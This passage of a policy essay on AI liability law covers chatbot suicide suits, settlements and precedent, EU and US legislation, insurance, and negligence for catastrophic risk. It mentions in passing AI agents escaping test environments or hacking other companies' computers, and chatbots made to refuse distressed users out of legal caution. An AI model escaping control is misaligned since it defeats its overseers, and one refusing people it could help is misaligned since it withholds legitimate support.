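| Chatbots | 5 settled suits against Character.AI; about two dozen against OpenAI by July 2026, plus 11 states | Users, families, states | Character.AI settled; OpenAI's cases are pending | Trial courts | None, though one judge gave provisional answers on product status and duty |

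None of these appellate rulings established which precautions are reasonable. The courts answered questions they could decide without hearing evidence, such as whether a duty existed or whether a statute barred the claim. Appeals judges did rule on precautions in *Carroll Towing* and *The T. J. Hooper*, but both were shipping cases, which American judges try without a jury. The appeals judges therefore had a trial judge's findings to review, not just a verdict.

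### Four explanations for the rulings

One explanation is that some fields had more claims. This fits crash design, where there were so many injuries that a tiny fraction of them was enough to change the law. But roughly 500 claims against Toyota did not lead to an appellate opinion on its software, and one settlement resolved most of the claims over the Equifax breach, which affected 147 million people. The number of separate defendants may matter more than the number of injuries. Several car manufacturers were fighting design claims in the 1960s and 1970s, and no single company could settle them all.

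Some plaintiffs also want a ruling. New Mexico took Meta to a verdict and then asked a judge to make the company pay for the harm, and either the verdict or the judge's order could lead to an appellate opinion. But other states with much the same public role settled with Meta in the second week of a trial. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* also offered to settle, and their case is now before the Eleventh Circuit because Tesla refused.

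Early appeals on questions of law explain more of the results in the table. *Larsen*, *Lemmon*, *Dittman*, *Tarasoff* and the school districts' case all reached appeals courts because the plaintiffs had lost before trial. But courts can also create a duty after a trial. *MacPherson*, the Buick case, reached New York's highest court after a jury had found for the driver. Wyndham got an early appeal, but the judges didn't decide whether its security was adequate.

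The losing side also needs a reason to appeal. Meta is appealing a $6 million verdict that it could easily pay, because thousands of similar claims remain. Toyota also faced similar claims when it lost *Bookout*, but it settled the next day. Pending claims can be a reason either to appeal or to settle, because an appellate ruling can set a binding precedent for other cases, while a verdict binds only the parties.

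The last two explanations are most convincing together. A plaintiff who loses early on a question of law has little left to lose by appealing, and a company that has just won has less reason to offer a large settlement. The pattern also suggests that rulings will tend to address questions of duty, because those are the questions on which plaintiffs lose early.

Comparing six chosen fields cannot establish causes, though. Crash design is famous partly because *Larsen* changed the law, and a comparison that starts with famous cases will miss novel claims that disappeared without a ruling. The fields also differ in several ways at once. Crash design had many claims, many defendants and early appeals, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered. To test causes properly, researchers would need to choose a sample of novel claims without knowing how they ended.

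### Limits on secret settlements

Some proposals would preserve information that settlements now hide, even if courts issued no more rulings. In *Testimony of Honorable Joseph F. Anderson, Jr*, Anderson (2007), a federal trial judge in South Carolina, told a US Senate subcommittee about a child who died riding an allegedly defective go-kart. The family's case settled for $1.4 million, and a judge ordered the parties to keep the settlement secret. Anderson later learned that the same model was still on sale.

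Anderson had earlier handled a case in which 350 people who lived around a lake blamed a company's toxic waste for their illnesses. The company agreed to pay $3.5 million, on condition that Anderson banned everyone involved from discussing the case and that the plaintiffs returned the most damaging documents. He signed the order and came to regret it. In 2002 his court stopped approving secret settlements in most civil cases. Opponents had predicted many more trials, but the court tried fewer cases in the next five years than in the previous five. This is weak evidence that the change didn't lead to more trials, since trials were becoming rarer in federal courts generally and the parties could still promise each other secrecy in a private contract.

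Laws on workplace harassment provide better evidence. California's STAND Act of 2018 bans settlement terms that stop people from disclosing the facts of harassment, sexual assault or sex discrimination claims. *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 250,000 case filings in Los Angeles from before and after the Act. The number of suits did not change sharply, and cases did not become much longer or more intensely litigated. In interviews with about two dozen lawyers and other practitioners, the employment lawyers suggested that settlement payments had not fallen, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

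A study of several states, Bullock and Hersch's *The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution* (2024), found larger effects. Using differences in state law, it estimated that the bans led people to file more discrimination claims in federal court, and that slightly fewer cases settled there and in arbitration. The two studies covered different courts, so both could be right, and neither found that settlement collapsed.

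The earlier repeat-player example helps explain why cases still settle. Publicity lowered the most the company would pay from $26 million to $11 million, still well above the family's $4 million minimum. A ban on secrecy would therefore leave plenty of room for a deal, but it could reduce the family's settlement by as much as $15 million. A South Carolina defense lawyer raised the same concern about Anderson's rule, warning that defendants fear published terms will "encourage others to sue," according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judges adopt rule banning secret settlements*.

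The STAND Act reduces this problem by letting the parties keep the settlement amount secret. It also lets the claimant ask to keep their identity private, which matters because some victims don't want their families or employers to know what happened. Parents might feel the same about a dead child's conversations with a chatbot. Bullock and Hersch point to the more serious risk that a company may refuse to settle unless the victim agrees to stay silent. The victim must then sue in public or give up, and may end up with no compensation.

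These laws also have a gap. *Illuminating Secrecy*, an economic analysis of confidential settlements, points out that no ban could effectively cover deals made before anyone files a lawsuit. Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family was one of those. The analysis adds that more information about past settlements would reduce uncertainty and help later parties settle. Disclosure could therefore tell AI developers more about earlier injuries but leave courts with fewer cases to decide.

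### Earlier appeals

Late rulings are a separate problem, and courts already have several ways to get rulings earlier. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway's refusal alone blocked an early appeal. But when a federal judge decides whether a suit can proceed as a class action, the losing side can ask the appeals court directly to hear an appeal. If Congress or the Supreme Court extended that procedure to new questions about AI liability, a trial judge alone could no longer block an early appeal on them.

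Another option is a certified question, in which one court asks a state's supreme court to decide a point of that state's law. This would spare federal judges from predicting state law in AI injury cases. But Florida and California, where many of the important cases are, don't accept such questions from federal trial judges, though some other states do. Conway could not have asked Florida's supreme court whether a chatbot is a product, and Judge Seeborg cannot ask California's in the Soelberg case. If both states accepted these questions, their supreme courts could decide whether chatbots are products before the parties had spent years gathering evidence.

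In state court, a party can ask an appeals court to intervene early by issuing a writ, as OpenAI could in the San Francisco proceeding. California's appeals courts refuse most such requests, but they could hear more of them when a question affects dozens of pending suits.

All three routes make cases slower and more expensive, and a large company can bear the delay and expense more easily than a family. Judges hearing early appeals have only allegations to work from, so they would rule more on duty and free speech than on precautions. If the first case had unusual facts or poor lawyers, its opinion could still bind later courts, as Judge Kozinski warned. The parties can also settle while the appeal is pending, as they did in the Piscataway case.

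### Keeping the orders that exist

Limits on vacatur would stop the parties from having a ruling withdrawn as part of a settlement. *Bonner Mall* already protects most federal appellate opinions from this. A stricter rule could require trial judges to find a public reason, beyond the parties' wish to settle, for withdrawing their own orders.

The drawback of a rule against vacatur is that a defendant who has lost a ruling could no longer offer money to have it withdrawn. Some defendants would settle earlier to avoid the ruling, and others would appeal, which could produce a binding precedent. The benefit for AI law would probably be small at present. Conway's order survived the Character.AI settlement without such a rule, and a trial judge's order may persuade other courts but doesn't bind them. The rule also wouldn't help when a suit ends before the judge decides, as the Grindr case did.

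### A model rule for judges

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes summaries of American law that courts often follow. Its best-known works, the Restatements, organize existing decisions into rules. In October 2024 the institute approved a project on AI liability, but chose to write "Principles," which can recommend rules where the law is undeveloped, instead of a Restatement. Mark Geistfeld, the law professor leading the project with Ketan Ramakrishnan, explained in the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated."

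The project should help a judge who has to rule on an AI case with few precedents. It covers bodily injury and property damage, so it could address a suicide or a car crash, but it leaves out defamation and privacy. The institute scheduled a June 2026 meeting for advisers and members to discuss a draft.

Such texts can change the law considerably. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* describes how the 1998 Restatement on product liability moved design claims towards a comparison of risks and benefits, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. But states still use different tests, and in 2015 Florida's supreme court declined to adopt the 1998 design test, so the article overstates the power of the institute's guidance when it says people often treat it almost like a statute.

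A model rule also has drawbacks. Its writers aren't accountable to voters, and they have to judge which precautions are reasonable without evidence from a contested trial. If they choose badly, many courts could copy the mistake. A model rule makes rulings easier to write, but it becomes law only when a court adopts it in a case, and the parties can still settle before that happens.

### Legislation: the AI LEAD Act and the European directive

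Legislatures don't have to wait for a case. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the US Senate's *AI LEAD Act*. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue AI developers in federal court. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the revised Product Liability Directive, is already in force as an instruction to member states to change their laws. The two texts take different approaches to the five questions:

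| Question | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is an AI system a product? | Yes | Yes, because software is |
| Does the law protect its output? | The bill aims to avoid regulating speech, but the First Amendment would still apply | The preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product |
| How far does the duty extend? | To anyone harmed, including by financial loss or mental anguish | To individuals, for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some losses of property and data |
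| Which precautions are reasonable? | Courts decide; design claims usually require a reasonable alternative | The plaintiff need not prove carelessness, only that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| What if a person's act comes in between? | The plaintiff must prove proximate cause; one type of claim covers foreseeable misuse | A third party's act does not reduce liability, but the victim's own fault can |

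Both texts settle the first question, and the American bill would go further than current negligence law on the third. The customer in Ramakrishnan's example, who was defrauded by an AI sales agent, would have a federal claim if the developer had been careless. But neither text lists the precautions a developer must take. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that statutes could require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, install effective safeguards and protect the most dangerous models from theft. Specific duties would give developers clearer guidance than "reasonable care," but would need updating more often.

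Some legislators would go further and shield developers from liability claims if they meet a set standard. California's SB 813, for example, proposed this for developers that complied with standards written by third parties, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Such a shield would offer certainty without a court ruling. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that these shields weaken the incentive to do more than the standard requires and could freeze safety practices while knowledge in the field is still developing.

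The *AI LEAD Act* page on wtfvote.us lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King signed on as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states adopt stronger protections. Other federal proposals would override much more. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations, which the Senate removed that July. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in March 2026 his administration recommended that Congress override them. Congress can abolish state negligence claims, which an executive order cannot do by itself. If it did so without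 creating a federal right to sue, courts would lose the cases through which they could make liability rules.

An article in AI Frontiers argues that Congress should act because fifty sets of state rules would burden small developers most, and because judges may lack the technical knowledge to make good rules. The strongest objection to the AI LEAD Act is that one of the legal claims it would create would hold developers liable for a defective product even if they had taken all possible care. That could discourage them from making useful products whose benefits go mostly to other people.

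A new right to sue also doesn't guarantee rulings. The bill excuses a plaintiff from proposing an alternative design if the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable." Courts would have to work out what that means, but developers could settle the cases they are most likely to lose. Albiston found signs of this selective settlement under the family-leave statute.

### Whether Europe will rule first

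The directive applies to products that companies first market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text put the date a day later, and the EU corrected it in May. While a developer still controls the software, it can also be liable for harm from a faulty update or from failing to provide a necessary safety update.

Two of its rules address the information gap between developers and injured people. A plaintiff with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causation if the plaintiff shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption. A family could therefore win without finding out exactly what went wrong inside a model,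 whereas the plaintiffs in the Toyota cases spent heavily trying to establish what had gone wrong.

Lower settlement rates could then produce more judgments from the same number of claims. If 88 percent of injury suits settle, as Barkai and Kent found in Hawaii, 100 suits leave 12 that a court might decide. If only 20 percent settle, as in many countries outside the United States, 15 suits leave the same number. The comparison is rough because the 20 percent figure covers civil cases of all kinds, and plaintiffs drop some of the suits that don't settle. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the directive is also likely to increase the number of claims.

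But the directive may make settlement more common. Its disclosure requirements bring European litigation closer to American litigation, and two sides with the same evidence can more easily agree on a settlement amount. A company facing a legal presumption that its product was defective will also have more reason to pay.

European judges have a procedure that American trial judges lack. Any national court can ask the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret a directive, even if neither party wants it to, and the answer guides courts in all 27 member states. A single trial judge could therefore get an authoritative ruling on when a chatbot's answer is a product defect and when it is only information. But the Court of Justice will not answer if the parties settle and end the case before it rules.

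Some of the questions for it are already visible. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for plaintiffs to use the presumption for complex products, although the directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient. The law firm counted three states that had put the directive into national law by August and five that had made no visible progress. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that Germany's parliament passed its version in October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. These delays matter because a person normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the state has put it into national law.

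The first rulings are probably years away, because someone has to be injured by a newly marketed product, sue and get through the national courts. American courts would not have to follow those rulings, but the rulings could still influence American developers directly, because OpenAI and Google sell much the same chatbots in Europe. A company that had to redesign a chatbot after losing in Germany might find it cheaper to change the product everywhere.

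The directive is also unlikely to resolve disputes over agents that escape during testing, because a company is exempt if it proves that it had neither marketed the product nor put it into service. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, already provides a full rulebook.

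## Whether developers take more care before courts have ruled

Lawsuits can make developers more careful by making them pay for injuries, and because a court can explain in its judgment which precautions would have been enough. When cases settle, developers still pay but get no explanation. Whether payment alone makes them careful enough depends on how much they expect to pay and how far extra care would reduce that amount.

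### How an unclear standard affects care

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled companies that cannot tell in advance how much care a court will demand. They found that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care or too much. A careless company might escape liability, which weakens its reason to take precautions. But each extra precaution improves a company's chance of winning in court, so it may spend more on precautions than the injuries they prevent would have cost.

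In the invented example below, a developer chooses between three testing programs. Standard testing is best for society because it has the lowest total of testing costs and harm. The developer would choose standard testing if the law clearly required it and a developer that did less had to pay for all the harm. The last two columns show what the developer expects to pay, including testing costs, when it is unsure how courts will rule.

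| Testing | Cost | Expected harm | Total for society | Developer's cost with demanding courts (chance of liability) | Developer's cost with lenient courts (chance of liability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1m | $20m | $21m | $19m (90%) | $6m (25%) |
| Standard | $5m | $10m | $15m | $10m (50%) | $7m (20%) |
| Extensive | $8m | $9m | $17m | $8.9m (10%) | $9.35m (15%) |

If courts are demanding, the developer chooses extensive testing. This costs $3 million more than standard testing, and the extra spending prevents only $1 million of harm, but it greatly improves the developer's chance of winning in court. The developer chooses basic testing if courts are lenient.

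Whether uncertainty leads to too much care depends on how courts calculate damages. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) explains an objection by the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, who imagined a cricket ground where a ten-foot fence is best but courts wrongly require eleven feet. If the owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for injuries that the extra foot would have prevented, those payments are less than the cost of adding it, so the owner keeps the ten-foot fence. Calfee and Craswell also found that uncertainty leads only to too little care under this damages rule.

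Schwartz thinks courts may follow Kahan's rule where they can easily tell which injuries were preventable, and hold the defendant liable for all the harm where they cannot. Nobody can identify exactly which suicides a better chatbot safeguard would have prevented, so developers may have reason to be overcautious. They might, for example, make a chatbot refuse to discuss distress even with people it could help.

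Settlements can avoid part of this problem. Suppose the developer in the example settles every claim for the same share of the harm, however much testing it did. It no longer needs to predict what a court would consider reasonable. It will choose standard testing over basic testing only if it pays more than 40 percent of the harm. At 60 percent, standard testing costs it $11 million in all and basic testing $13 million. Settlements can therefore produce the right level of care without rulings if they cover enough of the harm, but they may not cover enough because many injured people never sue. The developer also has to know which precautions work, and it learns little about that from its rivals' confidential settlements.

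### Evidence from medicine and car recalls

In 1998, Schwartz found no evidence on how legal errors affect people's precautions. Later research on doctors helps a little, and it is relevant because most paid malpractice claims are settled.

In 2013 the legal scholar Michael Frakes studied states that had switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national standards. After the change, the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 percent. Doctors apparently responded to what the law required, although Frakes found no associated change in patients' health.

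Frakes and the economist Jonathan Gruber later studied how the threat of being sued affects doctors in military hospitals. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over careless treatment there, but their families could. The researchers found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced hospital spending by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of lawsuits seems to have made doctors do more without making patients healthier. AI developers might respond differently, since most doctors have insurance that pays claims against them.

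Lawsuits can also improve safety by uncovering facts. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds that found evidence that private litigants' investigations helped start car recalls. A company that settles before discovery prevents much of that investigation.

### What the chatbot companies changed

Character.AI introduced limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would limit under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then end their open-ended chats by November 25, according to Fortune (2025). It also introduced a system for checking ages.

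On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in distress. The company wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so now. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It described this work as already under way. Parents had the controls by early October, when the company was still planning a system to predict users' ages (HLTH, 2025). After a court coordinated the California suits in 2026, OpenAI described further work on alerting a contact when a user may need support, and on testing its models in long conversations about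 mental health.

These dates are consistent with lawsuits having made the companies more careful, but also with other explanations. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies, and bereaved parents testified to the Senate. On October 13 California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots that lets some injured users sue. Two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI's announcement. The deaths, the press coverage and the lawsuits also came close together, so any of them could have prompted the changes. OpenAI probably began work on its parental controls before the Raines sued, because they were ready only a few weeks afterward. It could have started because of the deaths, because it expected lawsuits, or for commercial reasons.

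To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare Character.AI with a similar company that nobody had sued, but the other large chatbot companies faced much the same press and regulators. The dates still show that companies can add safeguards before any court has ruled. Character.AI made its first changes seven months before Judge Conway's order and announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors more than two months before the settlements.

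It is harder to tell whether developers chose the right safeguards. Blocking all teenagers from a chatbot is simpler than making it safe for them, but some may lose a source of help. A court deciding what reasonable care required would have to weigh these drawbacks against the injuries prevented.

### Insurance

Insurers could give developers the specific instructions that settlements don't provide. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests charging lower premiums to developers that meet safety standards, much as car insurers do for safe drivers. It also proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. An insurer that pays confidential settlements can learn which failures are expensive and use that knowledge to set conditions for its other customers.

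Some insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. An exclusion leaves a company to pay its own claims but does not identify any precaution it should take. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, does tie its insurance for AI agents to audits against its own safety standard.

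Insurers may have less influence over the largest developers, which can pay ordinary claims themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would be far too little to cover a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some researchers think insurers' ability to monitor customers is overstated, and that the most serious AI risks may be too uncertain to insure.

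### From self-harm to catastrophic harm

A ruling about a teenager's suicide would be only partly useful in a case where an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the kind of event behind Iowa's separate count against OpenAI. Judge Conway's reasoning that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk must take care could apply to both cases. Free speech would be a weaker defense in the hacking case, because hacking a computer does not express an idea. But a ruling on age checks would do little to help a developer decide how to isolate a test computer.

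Liability is also harder to establish when a criminal uses the AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case in which a developer releases a model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. A court might decide that the criminal's act relieves the developer of liability. Kierans and colleagues argue that it should not, comparing developers to nuclear operators, who remain responsible for harm by outsiders if their own security was inadequate. Victims also have to discover that AI was involved. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out, let alone identify the model.

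The damages could also exceed everything the company owns. Congress dealt with this problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required insurance and capped liability. A cap makes the industry insurable without reducing the harm an accident would cause.

Courts developed rules on car design from a long series of crashes, and each ruling could influence the next generation of cars. But some catastrophes may happen only once. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, the first judgment would come too late to prevent it. Whether the lawsuits then settled would make little difference to the victims' safety, though it could affect how developers behaved afterwards.

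### Ramakrishnan's qualified case for negligence

Ramakrishnan still sees an important role for negligence law in the development of the most capable models. Negligence law covers internal testing, theft of a model and free release of its code, whether or not anyone sold a product. It also lets a court consider benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. For example, a model that finds software flaws may help criminals attack computers but help many more people defend them. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without counting the benefit to defenders.

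He also argues that negligence works better when a developer could not pay for a catastrophe. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table uses his figures to show what each safety program would cost a developer that expected to lose everything in the catastrophe.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss of the developer's assets | Total for the developer |
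|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m |

Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic program. Under negligence, it could avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for that program and face no further liability, compared with $60 million for the basic one.

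Ramakrishnan says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programs. On these figures, the incentive is too small for the comprehensive program, even though that program has by far the lowest total cost for society. Even if courts required it, the developer would save money by choosing the basic program and risking bankruptcy. Adopting the advanced program saves money only if the developer sees less than a 40 percent chance of losing in court anyway, and without earlier rulings it may not be that confident.

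Liability can even give a developer a reason to test less and disclose less, because testing for dangers creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially serious for AI because the public depends on developers to discover the risks. A company that expects a ruinous judgment may also gamble on an even riskier project, since it has little left to lose.

In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was a better way to regulate AI than detailed rules, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging, and he wants laws that require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, with independent parties checking their work.

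### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil and his co-authors want liability to cover catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. They propose expanding punitive damages to account for uninsurable risks, and mention liability for "near miss" events. In a case about a smaller injury, a court would make the developer pay for the larger danger it had created.

Suppose a careless way of testing agents is expected to cause ten break-ins, each costing $2 million, and also carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $500 million, or $50 million for each break-in. A court could add that $50 million to the $2 million in ordinary damages for each break-in.

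Such an award requires estimating a very small probability, and experts may disagree enormously about it. The award would also be 25 times the compensatory damages, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times compensatory damages would be constitutional. The developer could still settle before a jury set the amount, as Toyota did in *Bookout*. But the threat of the award would make that settlement more expensive, so this proposal could increase care even if courts seldom made such awards.

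Weil prefers strict liability for some AI harms, and argues in a separate paper that negligence law cannot cover harms that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be careless. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

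### Ball's case for a safe harbor

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that courts are the wrong place to decide what developers owe to victims of their customers' crimes. He compares AI to electricity and telephones. Someone defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. Ball thinks a developer would face almost unlimited liability if it had to answer for everything people do with machine intelligence. He accepts that a developer should be liable when a model escapes from testing and defrauds people, because no customer misused it.

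Ball also objects that most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal and leave almost no precedent. Judges and juries with no particular expertise decide the few that go further, and he fears that one bad ruling could set back the American industry. These complaints are consistent, since each ruling matters more when there are few.

His alternative is a system of private regulators licensed by the government. A developer could choose one, meet its published safety standards and undergo yearly audits. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over customers' misuse unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a regulator lost its license for being too lenient, the developers it had certified would lose their protection. Developers would get clear instructions without waiting for courts to rule.

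One weakness in the comparison with electricity is that a developer can often monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones, while a power company cannot see what a customer plans to do with its current. Ball includes such monitoring among the safeguards he wants. Ramakrishnan's narrower answer to the worry about unlimited liability is that judges can dismiss some misuse claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty. That would protect useful models without a general shield, but it depends on court rulings, which are rarer when cases settle.

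### Safety frameworks as evidence of care

Developers already publish some of their own rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted in 2025, require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The laws cover dangers such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but they let developers choose most of the precautions. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks," a standard close to the Hand formula.

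A plaintiff could use these frameworks even if no earlier case had reached judgment. Suppose a developer promises to disconnect test computers from the internet, but its engineers leave one connected and an agent escapes. The promise is evidence that the company thought the precaution worthwhile. If the developer had made no such promise, its rivals' frameworks could still help show that the precaution was practical, much as Meta's new limits could in a suit against Snap.

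A plaintiff could also try to use a violation of one of these statutes as proof of carelessness, as some of the families suing OpenAI do with California's criminal laws. But if the company violated the statute by departing from its own plan, a judge might give the violation less weight, because the legislature never decided that precaution was necessary. A company that followed its plan could cite that in its defense, though it could still lose if the plan was inadequate.

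This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to "appropriate safeguards" has fewer promises to break than one that names each test and sets a limit for each result. If every company wrote a weak framework, weak precautions would become the industry's custom. A court could reject that custom under *The T. J. Hooper*, the case about tugboat radios, but not under the professional standard that Choi would apply to some AI work, which would let companies largely write their own legal standard.

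Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe if it skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. The most careful company would then set the benchmark for the others. It would have a reason to publish its safeguards, since rivals that failed to match them would face greater legal risk.
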